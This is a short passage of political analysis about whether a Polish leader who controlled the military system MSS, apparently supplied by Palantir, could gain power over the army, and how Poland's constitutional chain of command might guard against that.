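Poland commands its own army, so a Polish leader who controlled MSS might gain real power over that army. Dependence on Palantir could restrain such a leader slightly, because the company or Washington might withhold support during an obvious seizure of power. But they might also withhold it from a lawful government during a trade dispute. Poland's constitution provides a better safeguard. The president is supreme commander, but in peacetime must exercise that role through the defence minister, who belongs to a government that depends on parliament. Whether this safeguard extends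 to MSS will depend on who in Warsaw can change the system's settings.
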